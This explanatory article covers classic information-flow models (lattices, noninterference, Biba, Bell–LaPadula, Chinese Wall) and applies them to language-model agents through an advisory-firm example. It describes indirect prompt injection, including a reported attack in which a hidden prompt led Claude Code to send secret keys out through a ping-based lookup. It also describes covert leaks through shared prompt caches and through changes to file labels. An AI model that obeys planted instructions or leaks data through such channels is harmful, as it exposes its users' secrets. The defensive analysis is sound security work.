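# Bell–LaPadula, the Chinese Wall and information-flow control in language-model systems

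## How confidentiality labels work, and what a language model does to them

Information-flow control is the part of computer security that governs where data may go after a program has read them. It relies on labels, which are marks on pieces of data that record who may read them (confidentiality) or how far a system can rely on them (integrity). The first formal models of labelled data came from military computing in the 1970s, and others came later from finance. Since about 2024, researchers have rebuilt these models around language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model decides what files to search, messages to send and other software to run. The older models came with exact claims about what a reader without permission could learn. It is less clear whether those claims still hold when a language model does the reading, because it takes in texts with different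 labels and writes a single output.

Suppose an advisory firm holds confidential files on three clients: Oil Company-A, Oil Company-B and Bank-A. Ana advises Oil Company-A, and her colleague Ben advises Oil Company-B. All staff share one language-model assistant that can search the files and send email. The oil companies compete, so information from Oil Company-A's file must not reach Ben, and information from Oil Company-B's must not reach Ana. Bank-A competes with neither, and we assume for now that both advisers may read its file.

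### Labels, the lattice and the join

*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) distinguishes users, who are human beings, from subjects, which are running programs. Each subject acts for exactly one user, but a user may have several subjects running with different rights. Ana and Ben are users, and the assistant is one subject when it handles Ana's request and a different subject when it handles Ben's. An object is anything that holds information, such as a file, a database record, an email or even a single variable in a program.

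Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave the theory its mathematical form. Her model consists of objects, processes, a set of labels, a relation → between labels and an operation for combining labels. A → B means that information labelled A may flow into an object labelled B. Information flows from one object to another whenever information in the first affects the value stored in the second.

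Most of the structure follows from consistency, since a rule that allows some flows must also allow every flow they imply. If a program may copy *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c*, banning a direct copy from *a* to *c* has no effect, so the relation must be transitive. Copying *a* onto itself is harmless, so every label must allow flows to itself. Two labels that allow flows in both directions are equivalent and can be treated as one. These properties make → a partial order. It is partial because some labels, such as those of the two oil companies, allow no flow between them in either direction. Denning also assumes that the number of labels is finite and that there is a lowest one, for public data.

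The remaining requirement is that any two labels have a join, the least label at or above both, which serves as the label for data that combines them. Suppose a program stores *a* + *b* in *c*, and the rules forbid copying *a* into *c*. When *b* is zero, the program copies *a* into *c* anyway, so the label of the sum must be at or above the label of each part. It need not be any higher. If *a* and *b* may each flow to *c*, a program can copy them into two variables at *c*'s level and combine them there, so forbidding the combination would again protect nothing.

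Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a lattice that suits office documents. Here the label of a text is the set of people who may read it, and the join of two labels is their intersection. Combine a text readable by A, B and C with a text readable by B, C and D, and only B and C may read the result:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A has no permission for one of the texts and D has none for the other. The label {B} would be safe too, but it would shut C out for no reason, which is why the definition asks for the *least* label. The order takes some getting used to, since a label with fewer readers is a higher label. The lowest label is the set of all users and the highest is the empty set, the label of a text that nobody may read. (Labels can also list topics. In Denning's example of medical, financial and criminal records, a label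 names the kinds of record that a text may draw on, and the join is the union.)

For the firm, the labels work out as follows.

| Files that go into a text | Who may read the result |
|---|---|
| Bank-A | Ana, Ben |
| Oil Company-A | Ana |
| Oil Company-A and Bank-A | Ana |
| Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B | nobody |

Adding a source can shrink the set of permitted readers but never enlarge it. This causes label creep, in which labels become steadily more restrictive until almost nobody is allowed to read the outputs.

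An object's label may be fixed, or it may change with the object's contents. Ben's inbox has the fixed label {Ben}, so before the system sends a message there, it must check that the join of the labels on the message's sources may flow to {Ben}. A draft the assistant is working on can have a changeable label, in which case the system raises the label to the join and lets the work continue. Denning's model covers both arrangements.

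### Who may read, and where the data may go next

An ordinary permission system controls who may open a file. Sandhu gives an example of how little this achieves. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick copies the contents into a new file and, as its creator, gives Harry permission to read it. Harry now has the text, even though every permission check has passed. This can happen even if Dick is honest, because a text editor written by Harry could make the copy without Dick's knowledge. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, calls access control a "gate" because it allows or denies access but doesn't limit what happens afterwards.

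Under information-flow control, the copy inherits the original's label, so Harry cannot read it. Carrying labels along with data as a program runs is called taint tracking. Often the system cannot observe what a program does internally, so Sandhu assumes the worst case, that information passes from every object the program reads to every object it writes.

Rules of this kind describe a mechanism. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the result that a mechanism ought to secure, and called it noninterference: what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see. Their test works on sequences of commands. Take any sequence *w* that users might give to a machine, and delete from it every command issued by the group *G* whose activity is secret. Call the shortened sequence P(*w*). Run the machine on both, from the same starting state,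 and compare what a user *u* outside the group receives. *G* does not interfere with the outsiders if, for every *w* and every such *u*,

output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after P(*w*).

This requirement is strict, because a change in the secret inputs must change nothing that an observer with a low label can see. If the secret group creates a file, the system must tell an outsider who asks for it that no such file exists, since "Access denied" would reveal that it does. In the firm, Ben's answers must be the same whatever Oil Company-A's file contains and whatever Ana has been doing with it.

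Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains why so strict a definition is useful. A system can satisfy an access-control rule as written and still be obviously insecure, whereas noninterference states only the policy and specifies no mechanism. The definition is still limited, because Goguen and Meseguer consider only what the system itself outputs and exclude secrets that a reader infers from facts he is allowed to have.

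Noninterference is hard to enforce because information can move without anyone copying it. Denning's example is the line *if a = 0 then b := c*. When *a* is zero, the program copies *c* into *b*, which is an explicit flow from *c*. Information also flows from *a*, because anyone who can tell whether the copying took place learns whether *a* was zero. Denning calls this an implicit flow, and it occurs even when the assignment doesn't run. If *b* starts at 1 and the program runs *if a = 0 then b := 0*, a final value of 1 reveals that *a* was not zero, even though no instruction changed *b*.

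Implicit flows matter a lot for an assistant that takes actions. Suppose it emails Ben about a meeting only when Oil Company-A's file mentions a takeover. The email can reveal the takeover without containing a word from the file, and the absence of an email is informative too. Costa and colleagues establish a weaker property for their agent, explicit secrecy, which prevents secret data from being copied or computed into public outputs but does not cover what the choice of actions reveals.

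The text of an ordinary program at least shows both sorts of flow. The procedure in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* is simple enough to include in most compilers and can prove that a program's nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential input. Denning also describes a method of Fenton's that works while the program runs. The machine keeps a label for its current position in the program. When it enters a conditional, it raises that label to include the condition's label, and every write inside the branch must respect the raised label.

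### Integrity labels

Biba applied the same approach to protecting data from corruption. His model, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, gives subjects and objects integrity levels. Under its strict policy, a subject may read only objects at least as trustworthy as itself and modify only objects no more trustworthy than itself. This keeps untrusted data from reaching trusted objects, much as the confidentiality policy keeps secret data from reaching public ones. The report calls the integrity policy the "dual" of the confidentiality policy, since the permitted flows run in the opposite direction. Sandhu points out that the two are not fundamentally different, because one mechanism can enforce both if the integrity lattice is inverted.

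Mixing data therefore has a double effect: confidentiality goes up and integrity goes down. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan before running it, expresses this in one formula, with *c* for confidentiality and *i* for integrity:

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

The symbol ⊓ stands for the greatest level at or below both. In *APPA* (2026), another system for agents, a label also pairs a set of authorised readers with a level of trust, such as "suspicious" or "trusted".

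Biba's low-water mark policy lets a subject read anything, but if it reads a less trustworthy object, its own integrity drops to that object's level and can never rise again. The MITRE report warned that a subject could lose the right to modify objects it needed for its own work by reading a single low-integrity object, and that the only remedy was to restart it.

### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

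A language model on its own only produces text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), called its context, and generates further tokens one at a time. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a hybrid of such models and conventional software. An agent typically also has a memory and tools, which are functions for looking things up or changing things in an environment such as a mailbox, a file system or the web.

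In the system Costa and colleagues describe, the context begins with the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either ordinary text or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. The surrounding software, not the model, runs the tool or blocks the call. After running a tool, the software adds the result to the conversation history and passes the whole history back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. A component called the planner decides at each turn whether to query the model, call a tool or finish.

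Ana might ask the assistant to summarize the latest correspondence with Oil Company-A and email the summary to her manager. The assistant might then call a search tool, read the results, write the summary and request a call to the email tool. The email tool is a sink, a point where data leave the system or cause an effect. A sink is the natural place to check labels, because conventional software receives the model's request before any email goes out.

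The same history may contain text written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will retrieve, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Costa and colleagues imagine a request like Ana's in which one of the emails tells the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack of this kind on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and then run ping, a network command it could use without asking the user, which sent the keys out in a domain-name lookup. The agent could read the keys and run the command, and no rule governed whether it could pass the keys to the command.

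Labels can protect a system even when it fails to recognise an attack. A stranger's email enters the history with a low integrity label and lowers the integrity of the whole history, so the policy then refuses consequential calls such as sending email to an outside address. Confidentiality labels are separate, and can stop a restricted file from leaving even when there is no attacker and the model has misread the request.

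### Why a language model is a hard case

The source code of a conventional program shows which variables go into each value it computes. Any token that a language model writes may depend on any token in its context, and nothing in the output shows which. A summary of Bank-A's file might omit a paragraph or sound more cautious because Oil Company-A's restricted file was also in the context, even if the summary contains no name or figure from that file. Conversely, a sentence that matches the restricted file may have come from a newspaper.

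Denning's rule labels the result of a function with the join of all its input labels, so every output of a model gets the join of all the labels in its context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this as the default for agents and calls it "a conservative over-approximation". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as the only assumption currently available and considers it an open problem how labels move through a model. This default is in effect Sandhu's worst case, applied to a program whose inner workings no compiler can check.

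The default is safe but often absurdly restrictive. If both oil companies' files are in the context and a user asks for the date of the next public holiday, the label on the answer is an empty set of permitted readers. Software can label the context more finely, by message or by the website each passage came from, but this helps little unless something also establishes which passages influenced a given output. The problem gets worse with each turn because the whole history goes back into the model. The history's integrity level falls, much as a subject's does under Biba's low-water mark policy, while its confidentiality level rises.

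Instructing the model to keep the clients apart is unreliable because instructions and data reach it in a single stream of tokens. According to the same position paper, persistent attackers have consistently evaded attempts to separate instructions from data with markers. *APPA* therefore places the model outside the trusted part of the system, so that its guarantees do not depend on which tool calls the model proposes.

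Noninterference needs some adjustment for language models. Goguen and Meseguer's machine is deterministic, so the same commands always produce the same outputs. A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so Ben may get two different answers to the same question even when no secret is involved. A fair test has to compare the probabilities of the possible outputs, or fix the random draws and compare the outputs themselves.

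Labels on a context also don't cover what a model learned in training. Training stores information in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If the firm had trained its assistant on Oil Company-A's file, an answer to Ben could draw on that file even when the context held only public text, and the answer's label would be wrong. The guarantees examined from here on therefore assume that restricted data are in the context and not in the weights. Costa and colleagues make this assumption when they treat the model as trusted and public.

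They also treat the user's messages as public, which suits the firm less well. If Ana types a confidential figure into a question, the question needs the label {Ana}, just as the file does. Any notes the assistant keeps from her session need the same label and must stay out of the context when Ben asks a question.

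## The Bell–LaPadula model: no reading up, no writing down

A military model of the early 1970s gave standard form to the assumption that whatever a program reads may end up in whatever it writes. Time-sharing computers let many people work on one machine at once, and the armed forces wanted people with Secret clearances to use machines that also held Top Secret files. Operating systems could usually keep one user's programs from interfering with another's. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* explains that they could not stop a user with a low clearance from tricking a Top Secret user into running a Trojan horse, a program that does its advertised job but also does something the user would not have chosen. Some sites bought separate computers for their most sensitive work, despite the cost.

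The US Air Force wanted a formal definition of a secure system. Schell, Downey and Popek wrote working notes for the Air Force between August and November 1972, and these influenced the project. MITRE published the first report, Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems*, in March 1973. Two more volumes extended the mathematics. A consolidated version in 1976 applied the model to Multics, a time-sharing operating system with a directory tree much like those on present-day computers.

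### The two rules

A military label consists of a level, which runs from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret, and a set of categories, such as the projects a document concerns. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Top Secret with category A dominates Secret with category A, but Top Secret with category A and Secret with category B do not dominate each other. X dominates Y when Denning's arrow points from Y to X, meaning that information may flow from Y to X.

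Write λ(*s*) for the label of a subject, λ(*o*) for the label of an object, and ≥ for "dominates". In Sandhu's streamlined version, the rules are:

- **Simple security:** *s* may read *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*).
- **The \*-property** (pronounced "star-property"): *s* may write *o* only if λ(*o*) ≥ λ(*s*).

The Bell–LaPadula model is usually summarized as "no read up, no write down". Access must satisfy both rules, and the subject also needs an entry in a table of permissions, which represents the military idea that people should see only what their work requires. Users may edit the table, but they have no control over the two rules.

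The simple security rule comes from the handling of paper documents. The reason for the \*-property is the threat of Trojan horses. Suppose that, of Sandhu's three users, Tom and Dick have Secret clearances and Harry, who wrote Dick's text editor, has none. If Dick runs the editor as a Secret subject, it can read Tom's file, but any copy it makes must be Secret or higher, so Harry cannot open it. If Dick runs the editor as an Unclassified subject, it can write files for Harry but cannot read Tom's. The editor never has both permissions at once. The rules restrict flows only between different labels, so if Harry also had a Secret clearance, they would let him read the copy.

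The \*-property restricts programs, not people. A person with a Secret clearance may write an Unclassified memo, because the military trusts cleared staff to leave the secrets out. To write it on the computer, she logs in as an Unclassified subject, and for that session her programs cannot read Secret files. The rule also allows an Unclassified program to write to a Secret file it cannot read, which could damage the file. Some systems therefore allow a subject to write only at its own level.

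In *Secure Computer Systems*, the third MITRE volume, Bell (1974) gives the original reasoning for the rule against writing down. A subject that can read one object while writing to a lower one might copy data into the lower one. The lower object's recorded label would then be wrong, and the system would no longer control the data accurately. Bell notes that the rule also stops accidental damage, such as from a bug or an unexpected side effect, so the argument does not depend on hostility.

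### Trusted subjects

The \*-property would make some necessary work impossible if it applied to every program. A program that strips secret paragraphs from a report, for example, has to read the Secret version and write the Unclassified one. Bell recognised that the earlier volumes had assumed no subject could be trusted to keep information at different levels apart, and he dropped the assumption. His revised rule applies only to a chosen set of untrusted subjects. Trusted subjects must still obey simple security, but they may write down. Before a subject is trusted, someone must demonstrate that it will not mix information in the way the rule exists to prevent.

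Bell recalls in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (1988) that the exemption arose because MITRE's prototype of a secure UNIX system ran into difficulties with the original \*-property, which was too simple. But each exemption replaces a check on labels with an argument about one program. Such an argument may be feasible for a short filter with readable source code, but it isn't for a language model, because nobody can yet establish which parts of the model's context affected a given sentence. Under Bell's condition, a language model is therefore an untrusted subject.

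### Tranquility and System Z

Both rules compare labels at the moment of access, so a system that can change labels can satisfy the rules without protecting anything. John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory based two criticisms on this weakness and on the theorem Bell and LaPadula proved about their model.

Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem concerns a machine that changes state as it grants and withdraws access. A state is secure if every current access obeys the rules. If the machine starts in a secure state, and no step adds a forbidden access or keeps one that a change of labels has made forbidden, then every later state is secure too. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985) shows that this establishes little. McLean reversed the \*-property, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem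 for the result. The proof uses induction over states and would work for almost any definition of "secure".

McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, then described System Z, which starts in a secure state and has only one operation. Whenever a subject requests access to an object, System Z lowers every subject and object to the lowest label, adds the permission to the table and grants the access. Because all labels are now equal, no access reads up or writes down, so each state passes the test even though any subject can read any object.

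The obvious remedy is tranquility, the principle that labels do not change while the system is in use. McLean replied that the 1976 report does not include this principle, and that one of the report's rules for Multics breaks it. He also thought that a model that never allowed labels to change would be too restrictive to be practical. He proposed defining security partly by which changes are acceptable. But he was uneasy about his version because it still let a system lower a file's label whenever nobody had the file open.

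Bell answered that McLean had misunderstood the purpose of the model. It was an abstraction for analysing designs, like Newton's account of the planets, and it covered three stated aspects of security without claiming to cover every aspect. A designer who did not want System Z's step could forbid it, and the first volume had already included tranquility. Bell distinguished a strong form of tranquility, in which labels never change after the start, from a weak form, in which they change only when an authorised subject explicitly asks. He also argued that a design might legitimately include the step. Forward observers, soldiers who carry equipment close to the enemy, may need a function that overwrites every file before capture and then marks the blank files Unclassified.

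The example is good, but it also supports McLean. The relabelling is safe only because the files are erased first, and Bell concedes that the overwriting is invisible at the model's level of detail. Checking against the rules therefore cannot distinguish the observers' machine from System Z. Bell accepted that System Z meets the definition, but it remained in dispute whether this showed a flaw in the definition or that people expected too much of it. Either way, following Bell–LaPadula guarantees confidentiality only together with a rule about who may change labels. Multics adopted such a rule. According to *Multics Design Document MDD-002*, a label stays fixed until someone uses a special privilege or returns the object to the system, which for a file means deleting it.

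Raising a file's label can also leak information. Sandhu points out that an Unclassified subject may safely upgrade an Unclassified file to Secret, but a Secret subject may not. The upgrade hides the file from Unclassified users, so a Trojan horse running as the Secret subject could send them a message by choosing which files to upgrade. An office assistant with a tool for editing sharing settings could leak information by either loosening or tightening access. After reading Oil Company-A's file, it could share the file with Ben, or it could signal to him by withdrawing shared notes one at a time.

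### Covert channels and shared prompt caches

The two rules govern objects meant for storing and sharing data, but programs can also communicate through covert channels, which use parts of the system meant for other purposes. In Sandhu's example, a Secret program takes up a large amount of memory, and an Unclassified program then requests memory and learns from the response how much is free. By repeatedly taking and releasing memory, the Secret program can send a file bit by bit. It can do the same by varying the load on the processor. Other programs add noise, but standard error-correcting codes overcome it, and the data rate can reach several million bits per second if nobody has tried to limit it. Sandhu considers covert channels outside the scope of lattice models. Engineers have to look for them in the design and code of each system, and closing one usually reduces performance.

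Butler Lampson had posed the underlying question in 1973, calling it the confinement problem. He asked how someone can give data to another party's program and be sure that the program passes nothing on. The firm faces the same problem whenever its assistant sends a client's file to a language model that an outside company runs.

Such providers have created a channel of this sort to save money. A language model has to process the whole prompt before it produces its first token. With prompt caching, a provider stores the results of that work and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the later response starts sooner. If customers share the cache, one customer can infer from a fast response that someone else has recently sent the same text.

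*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) measured how common this was. The audit timed requests designed to hit or miss the cache and tested statistically whether the two sets of times differed. It detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of those shared caches among all users. Usually, a single earlier request by the victim was enough for detection. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. The count of eight may be too low, because DeepSeek's responses confirmed caching that the timings did not show. The figures date from early 2025, and providers can change their caching at any time.

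A boundary around the organisation protects the firm from outsiders but does not separate Ana from Ben. If their sessions share a cache, Ben can guess how one of Ana's prompts about Oil Company-A begins, send the guess and time the answer. Having to guess the wording limits what he can learn, but standard templates and known file names would help him. This attack needs no Trojan horse. An assistant under an attacker's control could do more, by sending one of two agreed prompts to signal a zero or a one. A separate cache for each label would close the channel, but the system would have to repeat work that a shared cache saves.

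### Three ways to place a language model among the labels

The firm can apply the two rules to its assistant in several ways. Each label is again a set of permitted readers, and the assistant may write to an inbox only if the assistant's label includes everyone who reads that inbox.

The simplest design is a single assistant that can read all three clients' files. Simple security then requires the assistant's label to dominate every file's label. Only the empty set does, so the assistant can read every file but cannot write to anyone. Ana could ask it a question but could not receive the answer. If the firm gave a compliance officer access to every file, the assistant could write to her, but still to nobody else.

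Alternatively, the firm can run a separate instance for each label: one for material that both advisers may read, one for {Ana} and one for {Ben}. Ana's instance can read Oil Company-A's file and, by reading down, Bank-A's. But it cannot add a note to the shared file on Bank-A, even if the note draws only on Bank-A's data. To do that, Ana has to switch to the shared instance, just as an officer with a Secret clearance logs in as an Unclassified subject. Neither adviser has an instance that can combine the two oil companies' files. If the firm also stops instances from reading down, so that each sees only files with its own label, Ana cannot combine Oil Company-A's file with Bank-A's either.

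Every added category doubles the number of possible labels, but organisations use few of them in practice, which limits the number of instances needed. Sandhu cites a military lattice whose four levels and eight categories allow 1,024 labels, of which only 21 were in use.

A design between these two gives the assistant a label that starts low and rises as the assistant reads. Bell's 1974 report already contains the mechanism. Each subject has a fixed clearance and a current level at or below it, and the \*-property uses the current level instead of the clearance. Bell introduced the current level mainly to save work, because the system could then make one comparison instead of checking every object the subject had open. An assistant acting on Ana's behalf has the clearance {Ana}, and a session might run as follows.

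| Step | Assistant's label afterwards | People it may write to |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts | {Ana, Ben} | Ana, Ben |
| Reads Bank-A's file | {Ana, Ben} | Ana, Ben |
| Reads Oil Company-A's file | {Ana} | Ana |
| Requests Oil Company-B's file | {Ana}; the system refuses | Ana |

The assistant can email Ben about Bank-A before it opens Oil Company-A's file, but not afterwards. If it has a half-written email to Ben open when it requests that file, the system must either close the draft or refuse the request, because Bell's rule for changing the current level requires every open object to fit the new level. The clearance caps the current level. In this example the firm fixed the clearance in advance by assigning each adviser to one oil company, whereas in the Chinese Wall model it depends on what the adviser has already read.

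If the assistant's label can only rise, the assistant will eventually be useless for anything shared, so the firm needs a safe way to lower the label. McLean saw that whether this is safe depends on what the program remembers. A program that remembers what it has read can write that information to a lower level once its current level is lowered. There is no reason to restrict what a program writes after closing the secret file if it remembers nothing. McLean could make sense of the \*-property only by assuming that a program's memory lasts until its level changes.

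That assumption was awkward for the programs of his day, but it fits a language model fairly well. As long as nobody trains the model on the conversation, it retains information from a session only in the context, in any notes the assistant has saved and in the provider's caches. Software can delete the context and start a new session at the lowest label. Saved notes keep their labels, so reading them must raise the new session's label again.

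### Whether unpredictability matters

An unpredictable language model poses no new problem for information that travels through labelled objects. The \*-property was meant to hold against a program written by the enemy, so it should also hold against one that misunderstands a request or obeys an instruction hidden in an email. It even prevents a leak that explicit secrecy alone would not, in which the assistant emails Ben about a meeting only when Oil Company-A's file mentions a takeover. Once the assistant has read the file, it may not email Ben at all, whatever the file contains, so Ben can infer nothing about the takeover from not getting an email.

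But the argument assumes that every read and write is checked, that the label accounts for everything the assistant remembers, and that the assistant cannot relabel files. An agent that can run arbitrary commands can violate the first assumption through routes that no label covers, such as the domain-name lookup that carried secret keys out of Claude Code. Covert channels also remain open, and the randomness of a language model's output does not close them, for the same reason that noise from other programs does not.

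Practical systems have needed trusted subjects, which are exempt from the \*-property. A program qualifies when someone demonstrates how it will behave, which is hard to do for an unpredictable assistant. Without such a demonstration, the assistant must stay under the \*-property, however rarely it would leak, and the firm has to put up with refused emails and restarted sessions.

The exemption for people may also fail. The military let cleared staff write unclassified memos because those staff knew which facts were secret. Ana may copy a sentence from the assistant's answer into the shared notes on Bank-A without knowing that it reflects something in Oil Company-A's file. The system can show her the answer's label, {Ana}, but not whether that sentence is safe to share.

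## The Chinese Wall model of Brewer and Nash

Under Bell–LaPadula, the firm had to decide in advance which oil company Ana would advise. The Chinese Wall policy, which financial firms use to manage conflicts of interest, lets her choose. A new adviser may open any client's file, but once she has opened one, she may not open the files of its competitors. Brewer and Nash (1989) formalized this practice in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, which is also the source of the firm's three clients. The UK Stock Exchange's requirements for such walls already had the force of law. In some countries, a firm was protected against charges of insider dealing if it could show it had enforced the policy.

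### The read rule and the wall

The model arranges data in three levels. An object is a file about a single company. All the objects about one company form its company dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. The firm has two classes. The bank class contains only Bank-A's dataset, and the petroleum company class contains the datasets of Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. Each dataset belongs to exactly one class (axiom A1).

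The system also keeps a matrix, N, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. The entry N(*u*, *r*) is true if subject *u* has ever had access to object *r*. Every entry starts as false (A3), and a subject with an empty row may open anything (A4). After that, *u* may open *r* only if every object *c* already marked in *u*'s row satisfies

class(*c*) ≠ class(*r*) or dataset(*c*) = dataset(*r*).

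Under axiom A2, the model's simple security rule, Ana may open a new file only if each file she has already opened concerns the same company or belongs to a different class. When the system grants her request, it marks the new file in her row.

Suppose the firm hasn't assigned Ana to any client, and she makes the following requests.

| Ana requests | Decision | Datasets in her row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
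| A file on Bank-A | Granted, because her row is empty | Bank-A |
| A file on Oil Company-A | Granted, because it is in a different class | Bank-A, Oil Company-A |
| A file on Oil Company-B | Refused, because it competes with Oil Company-A | Bank-A, Oil Company-A |
| Another file on Oil Company-A | Granted, because it is in the same dataset | Bank-A, Oil Company-A |

The refusal depends on which files Ana had already opened, since the label on Oil Company-B's file never changed. If she had opened that file before requesting Oil Company-A's, the system would have refused her Oil Company-A's instead.

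Two theorems show that A2 produces the intended wall. Once a subject has accessed an object, it can access only objects in the same dataset or in other classes (T1), so it can have access to at most one dataset in each class (T2). A third theorem shows that if a class contains *k* datasets, at least *k* subjects are needed to cover them all (T3). The largest class therefore sets the minimum number of staff, but more may be needed if analysts choose their datasets freely. Brewer and Nash imagine five analysts who each advise a different car maker and all choose Oil Company-A as their oil client, which leaves nobody to advise Oil Company-B.

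Separate conflict-of-interest classes cannot represent every pattern of competition. If Bank-A also traded oil, it would compete with both the oil companies and the other banks, but those two groups would not compete with each other. Lin argued in 1989 that a model should instead record conflicts between pairs of datasets.

### The write rule

Advisers also need to compare a client with the rest of its market. Brewer and Nash therefore reserve one dataset for sanitized information, which is company information disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. They assume that such disguising is possible. This dataset is the only one in its class (A5), so everyone may read it.

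A2 alone does not keep the two oil companies' data apart. Suppose Ana (User-A in the paper) has opened the files of Oil Company-A and Bank-A, and Ben (User-B) has opened those of Oil Company-B and Bank-A, as A2 allows. If Ana writes something from Oil Company-A's file into Bank-A's, Ben can read it there. He will then have information about both oil companies, although his row in N contains no violation of A2.

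The write rule, A6, stops the leak when Ana tries to write. A subject may write to an object only if A2 permits access to it and the subject cannot read unsanitized data from any other dataset. Ana can read Oil Company-A's file, so she may not write to Bank-A's. By the fourth theorem (T4), unsanitized information stays within its own company dataset, while sanitized information may flow anywhere.

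This rule severely restricts writing. Sandhu (1992) points out in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* that a subject that has read two companies' datasets cannot write at all. A subject that has read only one can write only to that one. Ana can therefore no longer update Oil Company-A's file once she opens Bank-A's. She also can't add to the sanitized dataset once she has read any client's file, so whoever prepares sanitized information has to work outside the rule, much like a trusted subject in Bell–LaPadula.

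### Can Bell–LaPadula express the policy?

Brewer and Nash claimed that the Bell–LaPadula model could not represent the Chinese Wall policy. They tried a translation in which each company dataset has its own category and each subject has a fixed set of categories, with at most one dataset from each class. With three classes of three companies, there are 27 ways to choose one dataset from each class. The two Bell–LaPadula rules then enforce the wall, but subjects can no longer choose their clients.

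The translation also fails when circumstances change. If Ben falls ill and a manager wants Ana to take over Oil Company-B, the firm may change her categories only if she has not yet opened Oil Company-A's file. Bell–LaPadula keeps no record of whether she has. Giving everyone every category lets them choose freely, but then Ana may read both oil companies' files. Brewer and Nash concluded that Bell–LaPadula can express either the mandatory part of the policy or the free choice, but not both.

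Sandhu's reply was a lattice in which each label has one position per conflict-of-interest class. The symbol ⊥ marks a class from which the data contain nothing. With banks in the first position and oil companies in the second, two joins show how it works:

[Bank-A, ⊥] ⊔ [⊥, Oil Company-A] = [Bank-A, Oil Company-A]

[⊥, Oil Company-A] ⊔ [⊥, Oil Company-B] = SYSHIGH

SYSHIGH is the top of the lattice, and no subject may have it. Ana's label starts at [⊥, ⊥] and rises as she reads. The system refuses any read that would raise it to SYSHIGH. She starts each session at a label at or below her own, and every program in the session keeps that label and obeys the ordinary Bell–LaPadula rules.

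This avoids most of the drawbacks of A6. After reading both clients' files, Ana can start a session at [Bank-A, ⊥] and update Bank-A's file. No program in that session can read Oil Company-A's file, so a Trojan horse cannot leak it. In a session at [Bank-A, Oil Company-A] she can write a report that draws on both clients, which A6 forbids, and Ben cannot open it. Ana could still type a secret from memory. Sandhu accepts this risk, as the military does with cleared staff, because a consultant who wants to leak a secret could do so by telephone anyway.

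Sandhu's lattice provides both free choice and a mandatory wall. But Ana's rising label serves the same purpose as her row in N, and the two Bell–LaPadula rules need an additional rule for raising it. Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024), in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, note that Sandhu describes this rise only informally. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the extra rule counts as part of Bell–LaPadula. Both approaches can be implemented in software. *FreeBSD Mandatory Access Control Usage for Implementing Enterprise Security Policies* (2007) builds the wall from Sandhu's lattice, using labels that the FreeBSD operating system already supports. *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring* (2009) expresses the wall as a formula over the record of past accesses.

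Kessler's *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992) relaxed the write rule in another way, by letting writes create new conflicts of interest. The system could let Ana write to Bank-A's file after reading Oil Company-A's, but it would then treat Bank-A's file as in conflict with Oil Company-B's. Kessler proves that no subject can ever obtain sensitive information from two objects in conflict. However, Ben may already have access to both Bank-A's file and Oil Company-B's. Capozucca and colleagues discuss a policy of this type and observe that one person's write could cancel another person's permission to read.

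### Checking the theorems by machine

Capozucca and colleagues also re-proved all four theorems using {log}, an automatic solver for statements about sets, and Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This forced them to settle what the 1989 paper had left vague. Brewer and Nash record only "access", without separating reading from writing. The team could not agree whether permission to write includes permission to read, so they modelled both versions.

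Capozucca and colleagues' version adds a second matrix, W, for current write permissions. When Ana opens Oil Company-A's file for reading and writing, the access is recorded in both N and W. When she then reads Bank-A's file, N gains an entry and W becomes empty. The original model also revokes her write access, but only implicitly, because A6 starts to fail. Capozucca and colleagues suggest that a system could warn the user before the second read, since she might prefer to keep her write access and leave that file closed. They also tested a variant that applied A2 to each read but left W unchanged, and found using {log} that it broke the write rule.

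T4 was the hardest theorem to verify. Brewer and Nash never defined a flow of information, and Capozucca and colleagues think that the original proof does not adequately justify its conclusion. They adapted a definition from Kessler, in which information flows along a chain of reads and writes by any number of subjects. The permissions need not all exist at once, because information written to a file stays there after the writer loses access. The proof shows that no step in such a chain can carry unsanitized information out of its dataset. It assumes that entries are never removed from N, so a system that deletes old entries loses the guarantee.

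### The subject when an assistant has memory

Brewer and Nash warn against treating each pair of a user and a process as a subject, because a user could then read two competitors' files through two processes without breaking A2. The same mistake is easy to make with an assistant that delegates work to sub-agents, which are further model sessions with their own tasks. Ana's assistant could send one sub-agent to read Oil Company-A's file and another to read Oil Company-B's. If each sub-agent had its own row in N, both rows would appear to comply with A2, even though both sub-agents would report to Ana.

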